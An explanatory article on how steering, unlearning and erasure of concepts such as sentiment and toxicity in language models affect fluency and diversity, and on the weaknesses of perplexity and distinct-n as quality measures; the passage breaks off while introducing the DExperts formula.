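# How removing or steering a concept affects the fluency and diversity of language model text

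## What removing an attribute means and how text quality is measured

When a language model continues a text, the continuation often has properties that the developer does not want, such as a gloomy tone, insults or a habit of returning to one topic. Researchers call such a property an attribute or a concept. Developers can make an attribute rarer in several ways, but each interferes with the process that also produces readable sentences. Researchers mostly check whether this reduces fluency, meaning how grammatical, coherent and natural a text is, or diversity, meaning how much the model's texts vary.

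A typical example comes from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI presented in 2019 and trained only to predict text. Given the prompt "That makes Americans second to Western European", it wrote "and Israelis in that number of military deaths from Iraq and Afghanistan". A developer might want less text like this without making the writing worse. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 further to avoid negative sentiment. Their version continued the same prompt with "in terms of the number of women with the highest level of education", followed by someone saying how proud they are. The new continuation no longer mentions military deaths, but it also changes the topic. Neither version is quite grammatical, because "Western European" needs a plural ending in the first and a noun after it in the second. The fair comparison is therefore with the original GPT-2, not with perfect prose.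 One pair of sentences cannot show whether the training reduced negative sentiment without making the writing worse. Testing that requires a definition of "removed" and a measure of writing quality that works on thousands of texts.

### How a model picks the next word

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

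Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, and even if each unlikely token has a tiny probability, their combined probability is large enough that sampling from the full vocabulary eventually produces a bizarre word. The text after it tends to become incoherent. To prevent this, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold *p*, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples only from that set. With *p* = 0.9, the toy vocabulary keeps its first two tokens, which have a total probability of 0.910. Their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third token can no longer appear. Lu and colleagues used the same threshold in their sentiment tests, so all the texts they compared, including those generated without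 removing an attribute, already excluded the least likely tokens.

An intervention can act on a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular text at each layer before producing the logits.

### Rarer, neutral or opposite

In its modest sense, removing an attribute means making it rarer in the model's output. More ambitiously, it can mean making the text neutral or replacing the attribute with its opposite. A developer who dislikes a model's gloomy continuations could want any of these, and they may reduce text quality by different amounts.

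For toxicity, the natural aim of removal is to make it rarer, and researchers measure it that way. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. Even if each continuation independently has only a 2 percent chance of being toxic, about 40 percent of prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation. But ordinary harmless text passes, since the measure doesn't require the opposite of toxicity.

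For sentiment, by contrast, the test that Liu and colleagues built and Lu and colleagues reused has a classifier label each continuation positive or negative, and the score is the share of positives. There is no neutral label, so even a flat sentence about a bus timetable counts as one or the other, whatever the developer would think of it. This makes it hard to interpret the result for a variant of the method in *DEXPERTS* that steered away from negative text but not towards positive text. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the classifier labelled just 4.43 percent of the variant's continuations positive. Liu and colleagues reasonably concluded that steering away from negativity gives too little guidance towards positivity, but the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining continuations were still gloomy and how many had merely become bland.

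The standard sentiment test measures whether text takes on the opposite sentiment, which requires removing one attribute and injecting another, or making it more common. Any loss of fluency that comes with a high score reflects both changes, so it may overestimate the loss for someone who would accept neutral text. Removal and injection do behave differently. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested injecting topics such as carrots and, separately, avoiding toxicity. Plain prompting and further training worked better than interventions on activations for injection, but worse for removal.

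### Steering, unlearning and erasure

Removing a tone of voice is also different from removing a piece of knowledge. If a model has memorised somebody's home address, it matters whether a persistent user could still extract it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats tests of whether the target's influence returns as part of the evidence. With negative sentiment, the developer usually wants to change how the model writes but keep its ability to understand such sentiment, because a customer-service model that could not recognise a complaint would be useless.

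The word "unlearning" is used both for removing knowledge from a model and for only suppressing its effects on behaviour, which causes some confusion. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by which of the two they aim to do. Lu and colleagues use the word for their work on sentiment. *Position* (2026) argues that the term is overused and lists several things that are called unlearning but remove nothing: lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling internal representations, and overwriting one answer with another. On that stricter view, training GPT-2 to be cheerful is suppression. Most work on style fits a broader sense, in which unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it no longer shows a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, regardless of what remains inside the model.

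Steering means pushing the output towards or away from an attribute with an adjustable strength, usually while the model is generating. It can act on the logits, as in *DEXPERTS*, or on the activations. In the simplest form of activation steering, the developer multiplies a fixed direction (the steering vector) by a number (the steering strength) and adds the result to the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" only for work on activations. In its terms, fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. The paper stresses that steering is reversible. Leaving out the vector restores the original model, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo.

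Erasure goes further than steering by transforming the activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them, for instance by a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. If activations had only two numbers and the first tracked sentiment, a positive text might sit at (3, 4) and a negative one at (−1, 4). Steering by +2 along the first number would move them to (5, 4) and (1, 4). Both would look more positive, but a classifier could still separate them because they would be as far apart as before. Erasure would set the first number to zero, which would put both texts at (0, 4) and leave the classifier no way to separate them. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a concept may leave traces along many directions, so zeroing one of them may not be enough. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026)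 classifies projecting out unwanted directions as activation steering, so the terminology overlaps here too.

The distinction between changing weights and changing activations is not sharp. Adding the same vector to a layer's output for every token is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, which is a weight. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that weight updates and interventions on activations are equivalent more generally, to first order. This equivalence holds for small changes but may break down for large ones. A developer who knows where a method acts can therefore tell how easy it is to switch off, but can tell less about how much damage to expect.

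### Perplexity

The usual stand-in for fluency is perplexity. A scoring model reads the text and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Since that product shrinks as texts get longer, perplexity takes the geometric mean and inverts it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

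If a scoring model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This matches the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the product would be 1/8,000 and the perplexity 20, so a single odd word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. In a continuation of 20 tokens, the maximum length in *DEXPERTS*, making one token a thousand times less likely raises the perplexity by about 41 percent.

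Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which isn't necessarily better. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency.

Researchers use the formula in two different ways, often under the same name. In one, a separate model scores the text that the changed model has generated. Liu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as the one they were changing. The scorer has to be a separate model because, as Macocco and colleagues point out, researchers don't know in advance how the intervention has affected the changed model's own probabilities. If the model had become overconfident, it would score its own text very favorably.

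In the other use of perplexity, the changed model itself scores held-out human text, which it did not see in training. Lu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles when they trained GPT-2 to repeat itself less. This measures how well the model still predicts human writing, but does not directly measure the quality of what it writes. A model that has learned to avoid negative words will give them a lower probability wherever they occur, so its perplexity on a human text full of complaints should rise even if its own prose is flawless.

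*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) measures text quality in two ways for the same interventions, and shows that the two results can differ. The changed model scored 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and a separate model, Mistral-7B, scored the generated text. The experiments reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The methods included ActAdd, which adds the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts, and Mean-AcT, which shifts activations by the difference between the averages for toxic and non-toxic text. A third method, Linear-AcT, also rescales the activations.

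| Gemma2-2B | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.17 | 13.98 | 6.68 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 14.69 | 6.67 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 7.59 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 7.99 |

Linear-AcT raised perplexity by about 6 percent on Wikipedia and by about 20 percent on generated text. The methods also rank differently on the two measures. Mean-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity less than ActAdd did, but it raised perplexity on generated text considerably, while ActAdd did not raise it at all (though ActAdd also hardly reduced toxicity). The Wikipedia increases are small partly because, for each method with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the setting that reduced toxicity most while adding less than 1 to Wikipedia perplexity. They applied no such limit to the generated text.

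### Distinct n-grams

The common measure of diversity is distinct-n, or dist-n. An n-gram is *n* tokens in a row, so a bigram is a pair. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) counted the distinct n-grams in a chatbot's replies and divided by the total number of words generated, to avoid favoring long replies.

If each word counts as a token, "the food was good and the food was good" has nine tokens and eight bigrams. Three of the bigrams ("the food", "food was" and "was good") occur twice, so only five are different. The original version of dist-2 divides the number of different bigrams by the number of tokens, which gives 5/9, or about 0.56. Dividing by the eight bigrams instead would give 0.63, so it matters which version a paper uses. The original version can never reach 1, because a text always has fewer bigrams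 than tokens. For continuations of exactly 20 tokens, the maximum is 0.95 for dist-2 and 0.90 for dist-3. GPT-2 scored 0.85 on both in the toxicity experiments of Liu and colleagues, which leaves little room for higher scores.

A low score can come from a text that repeats itself, like the sentence about the food, or from texts that are each fine but all alike. Li and colleagues found the second problem in a chatbot trained on film subtitles. In 32 percent of its responses, it gave one of four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", neither of which repeats a word.

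Dist-n detects repetition across texts only when those texts are counted together. Liu and colleagues computed it over the 25 continuations of each prompt. If all 25 were the same 20-word sentence with no word used twice, dist-1 would be 20/500, or 0.04, although the sentence alone would score the maximum of 1. Repetition within a continuation also lowers dist-n, so a low score does not distinguish between the two problems. Computed this way, dist-n also misses a model's drift to the same subject on every prompt, as long as the wording varies within each set of 25.

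Other measures separate repetition within a text from similarity between texts. Holtzman and colleagues counted how many texts ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times, and separately computed Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the others. When GPT-2 sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, fewer than 1 percent of its texts ended in a loop, close to the human rate of 0.28 percent. Its Self-BLEU was 0.39, against 0.31 for human text, so its texts resembled one another more than human texts do.

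Macocco and colleagues make the same distinction. They measure diversity within a text by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and diversity between texts by their average similarity in meaning. They caution that part of a measured loss of diversity between texts may be what the developer wanted, because continuations that all have to be about carrots will resemble each other.

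## Whether perplexity and distinct n-grams track quality

To show that an intervention did little harm, researchers usually measure perplexity and dist-n before and after it. If neither changes much, they conclude that the model still writes as well as it did. *VISPA* (2026), which steers a model's activations towards chosen human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and calls this "minimal degradation".

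Whether a 15 percent rise in perplexity is minimal depends on how much it reduces fluency, and the field has no agreed threshold. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) gives some idea because it reports both measures. It compares simple steering with a version that corrects for overlap between the steering vectors, which makes the steering stronger. Without steering, mean perplexity was 2.27 and mean fluency 4.16. Simple steering changed these to 2.48 and 3.98, and corrected steering to 2.60 and 4.00. Corrected steering therefore raised perplexity by 15 percent, as in *VISPA*, and lowered fluency by only 0.16. But it also had higher perplexity than simple steering, even though its fluency score was practically equal and marginally better.

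### Perplexity against judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether perplexity agrees with direct ratings of fluency. They used four models, SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). Each came in two forms: a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. The researchers injected 60 concepts, such as carrots, kidneys and golf, using five methods. The simplest was a prompt telling the model that it specialises in the topic. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 400 sentences about the concept. The remaining three methods steer activations:

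- ITI (inference-time intervention) trains a linear classifier to separate activations from texts with and without the concept, then pushes new activations in the direction the classifier has learned.
- CAA (contrastive activation addition) averages the differences between activations from paired texts with and without the concept, and adds the result at every new token.
- Linear-AcT shifts and rescales activations so that their distribution comes closer to that of texts with the concept.

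Each model generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of concept and method, using generic prompts such as "Tell a story". Another language model, OLMo2-32B, rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, for presence of the concept and for how well it followed the prompt.

The judge is a usable but imperfect substitute for a human reader. The researchers checked it by rating about 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for presence of the concept and 0.46 for following the prompt. On fluency, judge and human gave the same rating 85 percent of the time and opposite extremes in only 15 cases. The researchers agreed with one another more closely,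 with an average kappa of 0.82 across the measures on a shared set of 30 texts.

Across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and intervention, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, so a good measure would have had a correlation close to −1. The type-token ratio, which measures variety of wording within a text, correlated with fluency at 0.81. The table gives the perplexities of four continuations from the study and type-token ratios calculated from their wording.

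| Continuation | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity because it repeats itself, which makes the next word easy to predict. Such repetition was common when steering succeeded. For example, Linear-AcT made SmolLM3-3B write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. Fine-tuning raised perplexity. Asked to describe a sound, with socks as the concept, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is better writing than most of what these models produce, but texts like it have higher perplexity because their words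 are hard to predict.

The correlation of 0 doesn't prove that perplexity is always useless. With only 48 averages, the true correlation could be as large as roughly 0.3 in either direction because of sampling error. Combining base and instruction-tuned models may also have hidden a relationship. The instruction-tuned models wrote shorter texts with a richer vocabulary, which raises perplexity, and their fluency was close to the maximum. Steered base models often looped, which lowers both perplexity and fluency. Perplexity might therefore track fluency within one of these groups even though the overall correlation is zero. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging single texts. But the 48 averages compare models and interventions, so their result gives little support for that use.

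The high correlation for the type-token ratio also calls for some caution. The judge's instructions gave repetitive text as an example of what deserves a 0 for fluency, so a measure of repetition was bound to correlate with its scores. Shorter texts also tend to have higher type-token ratios, which would favor the fluent instruction-tuned models. The researchers sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.6, much lower than the 0.9 that Lu and colleagues used for GPT-2, and this probably made loops more frequent. They acknowledge that the ratio may not be sensitive enough for future methods whose damage is subtler than repeating the target word.

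### Which methods lost fluency

When the steering methods succeeded in injecting a concept into a base model's text, the text became much less fluent and strayed from the prompt. Among these methods, CAA best balanced injecting the concept with keeping the text fluent. Prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more relevant to the concept and more fluent than steering did.

Instruction-tuned models scored much better on fluency after steering, near the maximum of 2, but mostly because steering had failed. The concept appeared barely more often than in the unmodified models' text, and most continuations were indistinguishable from theirs. Larger models were also harder to steer. A fluency score therefore means little without a measure of whether steering worked, because an intervention with no effect leaves fluency unchanged.

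The removal experiments used prompts designed to provoke toxic text. ITI, CAA and Linear-AcT learned from 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic examples, while fine-tuning used 455 toxic prompts paired with harmless continuations. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Instruction tuning also weakened steering for removal, but less than for injection, and toxicity usually fell at least a little.

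The reversal may arise because injecting carrots means bringing one subject into a text about anything, and injecting it more strongly makes the model repeat the word. Non-toxic text can be about any subject, so there is no single word to repeat. If this is right, removal should produce fewer of the loops that weakened the link between perplexity and fluency. The study leaves this open, because its correlations with fluency come from the injection experiments. It also tested removal only on toxicity.

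### Why bad text can have low perplexity

A simple calculation shows how repetition like the carrot loop lowers perplexity. Suppose a text has 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 repeated tokens that the scoring model gives a probability of 0.95 each. The perplexity of the whole text is the square root of 20 × (1/0.95), or about 4.6, so the repetition cuts perplexity by more than three quarters even though it makes the text worse.

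Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how repetition affects perplexity in 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, using GPT-2 Large as the scoring model. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8, and no passage's perplexity rose.

Part of that drop comes from length. Wang, Deng and colleagues also found that passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and that values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Early tokens are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. An intervention that makes a model stop sooner can therefore raise perplexity without making any sentence worse. Giving all texts the same length avoids this problem, and scoring a continuation with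 its prompt as context should reduce it.

Text length doesn't fully explain why perplexity can fail to track quality. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) started from Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 256 tokens, most of which should be long enough to have stable perplexity. Adding 30 copies of each paragraph's last four tokens lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 21.8 to 8.1. The probability of the repeated phrase rose with each copy.

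The same study also strung together the most frequent four-token sequences in English, producing text such as "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". Such text is meaningless but could still mislead scores based on probability, because the later tokens in each phrase are easy to predict, which can make up for the awkward jumps between phrases. A steered model that falls back on stock phrases could get an undeservedly good score for the same reason.

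Averaging perplexity can also hide damage, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If one text's perplexity falls from 17 to 4 because it loops, and another's rises from 17 to 30 because it breaks down, the mean is still 17. Extreme values can also dominate the mean. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last token of each passage once, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 235, although perplexity rose for 70 percent of the passages. A few passages with enormous perplexities had determined the mean. Reporting the median as well would reveal this, but the median can stay the same while texts on either side of it get worse.

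Averaging over tokens can hide errors within a single text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some sequence correctly and with high confidence at every length, then once the strings are long enough, there is another sequence that it copies wrongly with almost as low a perplexity.

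A model can make an error in a long text while perplexity stays close to its minimum of 1. Suppose a model has to copy two strings, one of 1,000 zeros and one of 999 zeros followed by a one. As such strings get longer, the two inputs become nearly indistinguishable to the model, so it may end both copies with a zero. If it gives the correct final one a probability of 0.001 and every other token a probability close to 1, the perplexity of the correct answer is about 1.007. The same error would raise perplexity far more in a continuation of 20 tokens. The proof is about copying, not prose, but averaging over a long answer dilutes a wrong name or a missing "not" in the same way.

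Veličković and colleagues also show how confidence affects perplexity when the changed model scores text it did not write. On a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always 99.9 percent confident has a perplexity of 2.0. A model that is right only 80 percent of the time but always 80 percent confident has a lower perplexity, 1.65. An intervention that makes a model overconfident can therefore raise its perplexity on human text even if its most likely next words are as good as before.

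### What dist-n can hide

Repetition lowers perplexity, so it makes sense to also report dist-n, which should expose a loop because a loop has few distinct n-grams. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* describes measuring repetition or n-gram variety as established practice for this reason. This leaves open whether a stable dist-n means that the text is still varied.

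When researchers divide the number of distinct trigrams by the number of tokens, dist-3 has a ceiling below 1 in short texts, and a small drop near that ceiling can represent a large proportional increase in repetition. GPT-2's dist-3 of 0.85 in the toxicity experiments in *DEXPERTS* was already close to the ceiling. If all 25 continuations of a prompt have exactly 20 tokens, there are 500 tokens and 450 trigrams, so dist-3 cannot exceed 0.90. A dist-3 of 0.85 means that 425 of the trigrams are different and 25 are repeats. If dist-3 fell to 0.83, there would be 35 repeats, an increase of 40 percent.

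*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of n-grams rather than by the number of tokens, so the maximum score is 1 regardless of the text's length. Dividing by tokens penalizes a model for stopping early even if it never repeats itself, because the maximum dist-3 is 0.90 for a text of 20 tokens but 0.80 for one of 10.

For most texts, though, the stronger effect of length is to lower the distinct-n score. Every additional word adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the count of different words, and even skilled writers have to repeat "the" and "of". Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew sets of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles and from an artificial distribution of words. In both cases dist-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer, even though the artificial distribution never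 changed. Psychologists measuring children's vocabulary had run into the same problem decades earlier, because children who talked more scored worse.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. It divides the number of different tokens *N* by the number one would expect if all *C* tokens came at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely tokens:

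EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The researchers tested EAD on ten chatbot methods whose replies human raters had scored for diversity. On everyday dialogues, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.42 for the original dist-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles the difference was smaller, with 0.62 for dist-1 and 0.65 for EAD. Even the original dist-1 therefore partly tracks human judgments of diversity, though ten methods are too few for precise estimates.

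The correction has much less effect on small sets of text. 500 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu, Sabour and colleagues used in their simulation, would include about 496 different ones. EAD would therefore differ from dist-1 by less than 1 percent for 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. Real text repeats common words much sooner than random draws would, so the length effect remains. Comparing texts of equal length is a more direct remedy. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) does this by ranking each response's diversity among responses of the same length. The approach also works for measures that tend to favor longer texts, such as one score for stories.

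Length is easy to control for, but dist-n also doesn't measure whether the words make sense, which is harder to correct. Rearranging "the food was good and the food was good" into "good the was food and food the good was" makes all eight bigrams different and raises dist-2 from 0.56 to 0.89. Steering that scrambles a model's grammar could therefore appear to increase diversity. Perplexity would normally be high for the scrambled sentence, just as dist-n would be low for the carrots example.

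Perplexity and dist-n together detect more failures than either does alone, but they still miss some. "The film was dull" and "That movie bored me" are both fluent and share no words, so dist-n counts them as completely different even though they mean nearly the same thing. A model that has lost its negative sentiment and now answers every prompt with newly worded encouragement could therefore keep normal scores on both measures. Neither measure compares the text with the prompt, so both would also miss fluent, varied text that is unrelated to the question.

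### Other measures of variety

The type-token ratio is closely related to dist-1, but Macocco and colleagues computed it separately for each text and then averaged the results, whereas dist-1 is usually computed over a whole set of texts. Computing the ratio per text makes it useful for finding loops, which explains how a measure of vocabulary can track fluency when loops are the main kind of damage. But it can't detect whether different texts resemble each other.

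Self-BLEU is designed to measure repetition across a set of texts. It measures how many of each text's n-grams also occur in the others, so a lower score means more diversity. A set of 25 texts that each loop on a different phrase would still score as diverse, because the texts share few n-grams. Adding texts to the set can also raise the score, because each text is then compared with more n-grams. A score from ten outputs per prompt, as in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, is therefore not comparable with a score from a thousand.

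Self-BLEU still compares wording, so it misses paraphrases. Embedding similarity detects them better. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then average the similarity over all pairs of texts. In the examples of Macocco and colleagues, the carrot loop and the sentences about vitamin A had a similarity of 0.47, while a sentence about London's population and the one about the rabbit had −0.06. Across their experiments, this measure also predicted very well how strongly a method had injected its concept.

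Distinct n-grams should be easier to interpret as a measure of harm when a developer removes an attribute than when one injects it. Non-toxic texts don't need to share a subject, so if a model's outputs become much more alike after toxicity is removed, the model is probably writing about only a few safe topics.

N-gram entropy measures how evenly a text's n-grams are distributed. If *f(k)* is the share of all n-grams that are of type *k*, then

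entropy = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

Eight different bigrams that each occur once have an entropy of 3 bits, and the entropy is lower if some of the eight repeat. The sentence about the food has an entropy of 2.25 bits, while its scrambled version has 3 bits.

Some papers on unlearning call this quantity "fluency". *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as a weighted average of bigram and trigram entropy and uses it to compare its method, PERMU, with 13 others. The scrambled sentence counts as more fluent than the original under the bigram part of this definition.

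A second problem is that entropy depends on length. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, average scores were mostly around 4.3. On one part of ZsRE, a set of factual questions with short answers, they were between 0.33 and 0.55. These low scores reflect short answers rather than a lost ability to write, since a correct two-word answer has only one bigram and therefore a bigram entropy of zero. PERMU scored roughly twice as high as the other methods on the ZsRE questions that the model was supposed to forget, possibly just because it gave longer answers.

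N-gram entropy also did not clearly reflect the damage that the researchers saw in individual answers. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, the model answered a question about an author's first book by repeating a garbled version of her name. After unlearning with PERMU, it gave a readable but wrong title. Yet the average entropy scores on the questions to be forgotten were almost identical, at 4.67 for gradient ascent and 4.72 for PERMU. The garbled answer may have been unusual, but n-gram entropy gives little indication of how often such failures occur.

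### Changes in diversity after unlearning and steering

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows that unlearning can reduce diversity on subjects the developer never meant to affect. The researchers tried to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, forget some of TOFU's invented authors. They started with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad examples. They found that a model could appear to have forgotten when it always gave its most likely answer, but could still reveal the information when they sampled many answers.

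To prevent this, they added a term that reduces the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on the questions to be forgotten. Here entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so lowering it makes repeated samples more alike. They also added an opposing term for the questions to be retained. The full training loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = L_NPO + λ_f × H_forget + λ_r × H_retain

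where *H* is the average entropy on each set, λ_f is positive and λ_r is zero or negative. With a negative λ_r, training favors higher entropy on the retained questions.

The researchers then sampled answers to questions about real authors and world facts, which they had not used in training, and measured diversity as 1 minus self-BLEU. With only the forgetting term added (λ_f = 1), diversity was lower than after NPO alone. Making the opposing term's weight, λ_r, more negative restored diversity and eventually raised it above NPO's level. Because the NPO model had already gone through unlearning, the loss came from the forgetting term, which sharpened the model's probabilities. TOFU's general measure of usefulness hardly changed, at 0.499 for NPO alone, 0.496 with only the forgetting term, and between 0.490 and 0.509 with both terms.

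This is good evidence that a standard test of usefulness can miss a loss of diversity, and that developers can correct such a loss during training. It is less certain whether the correction improved the answers. If a question about a world fact has only one right answer, more varied wording adds little value. Self-BLEU would also count varied wrong answers as diversity, although the stable usefulness scores make a large increase in errors unlikely.

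Steering can also increase diversity. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families to write training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Slovak. They built a "language" vector from the difference between activations for the target language and for the others, and a "quality" vector that pointed from machine-translated text towards human writing. They then trained small classifiers on the generated examples to test whether the text was useful as well as varied.

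Lexical diversity here is the share of three-character sequences that are distinct, and diversity of meaning is the average distance between embeddings. Without examples in the prompt, steering generally raised both, especially in the smaller models and at early layers. Gemma 2 27B was the main exception. With examples in the prompt, the results were less consistent. The table shows the percentage changes in that setting for steering at early layers.

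| Model | Language vector: lexical | Language vector: meaning | Quality vector: lexical | Quality vector: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −10.6 | +11.7 | +10.8 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +43.2 | +57.0 | +14.0 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −29.7 | +44.0 | +8.2 | +15.6 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the language vector reduced lexical diversity, measured with n-grams, by 30 percent and increased diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, by 44 percent. Whether variety appears to fall or rise therefore depends on the measure. Some of both changes may come from broken text, because the figures average over all steering strengths and the Llama models often produced repetitive or empty outputs at the higher ones.

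A language model's ratings of the generated texts support this suspicion. For the same model and vector at early layers, the ratings for fluency, correct language and correct label all fell by about 10 percent. The quality vector changed them only slightly. The classifiers usually improved despite the lower ratings. With examples in the prompt, early steering with the language vector on Llama 3.1 70B raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, by an average of 2.3 points, and the quality vector raised it by 2.9. These gains are for the best steering strength, which the researchers chose separately for each language and task using validation data. The text at that strength may well have been cleaner than the averages for diversity and fluency suggest.

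## Changing word probabilities during generation

A developer who wants less gloomy text can adjust a model's output without changing its weights, by intervening after the model computes its logits and before the program draws the next token. Much of what researchers know about how this harms fluency and diversity comes from experiments on GPT-2 between 2019 and 2023. In 2021, Liu and colleagues built the benchmark that became the standard test for steering sentiment. Current work uses newer models, finer distinctions than positive and negative, and language models as judges, but it still builds on these earlier methods.

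### The sentiment benchmark

The prompts are the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Liu and colleagues kept prompts of 4 to 10 tokens and drew 100,000 of them at random. For each one, GPT-2 Large, the model they wanted to steer, wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. A classifier trained on film reviews labelled every continuation positive or negative, and the researchers used the labels to put together three sets of prompts:

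- 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations were positive
- 2,500 negative prompts, for which none were
- 2,500 positive prompts, for which 24 or 25 were

To test a method, researchers generate 25 steered continuations per prompt and report the share that the classifier labels positive, the mean perplexity under GPT-2 XL, and dist-1 to dist-3. Steering negative prompts towards positive text is the hard case, because these prompts often lead into bad news.

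GPT-2 scores zero on the negative prompts because of how they were selected, which makes every other method look slightly better by comparison. A prompt that gets a positive continuation one time in 30 will produce 25 negative continuations in a row 43 percent of the time. If all rates of positive continuations were equally common among prompts, about 3.7 percent of new continuations from unsteered GPT-2 on the negative prompts would be positive. A score of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a method steers at all.

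The classifier may also favor Liu and colleagues' method over competitors trained on other data, because both the classifier and the method were trained on SST-5, a collection of film reviews. The advantage is probably small, since retraining one competitor, GeDi, on SST-5 made its control of sentiment slightly worse.

### The DExperts rule

The method of Liu and colleagues, DExperts, runs three models side by side. One is the original GPT-2. Another, the expert, is a copy fine-tuned on about 5,000 positive film reviews, and the anti-expert is a copy fine-tuned on about 4,700 negative ones. At each step all three read the text so far and compute logits, which the method combines:

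P′ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

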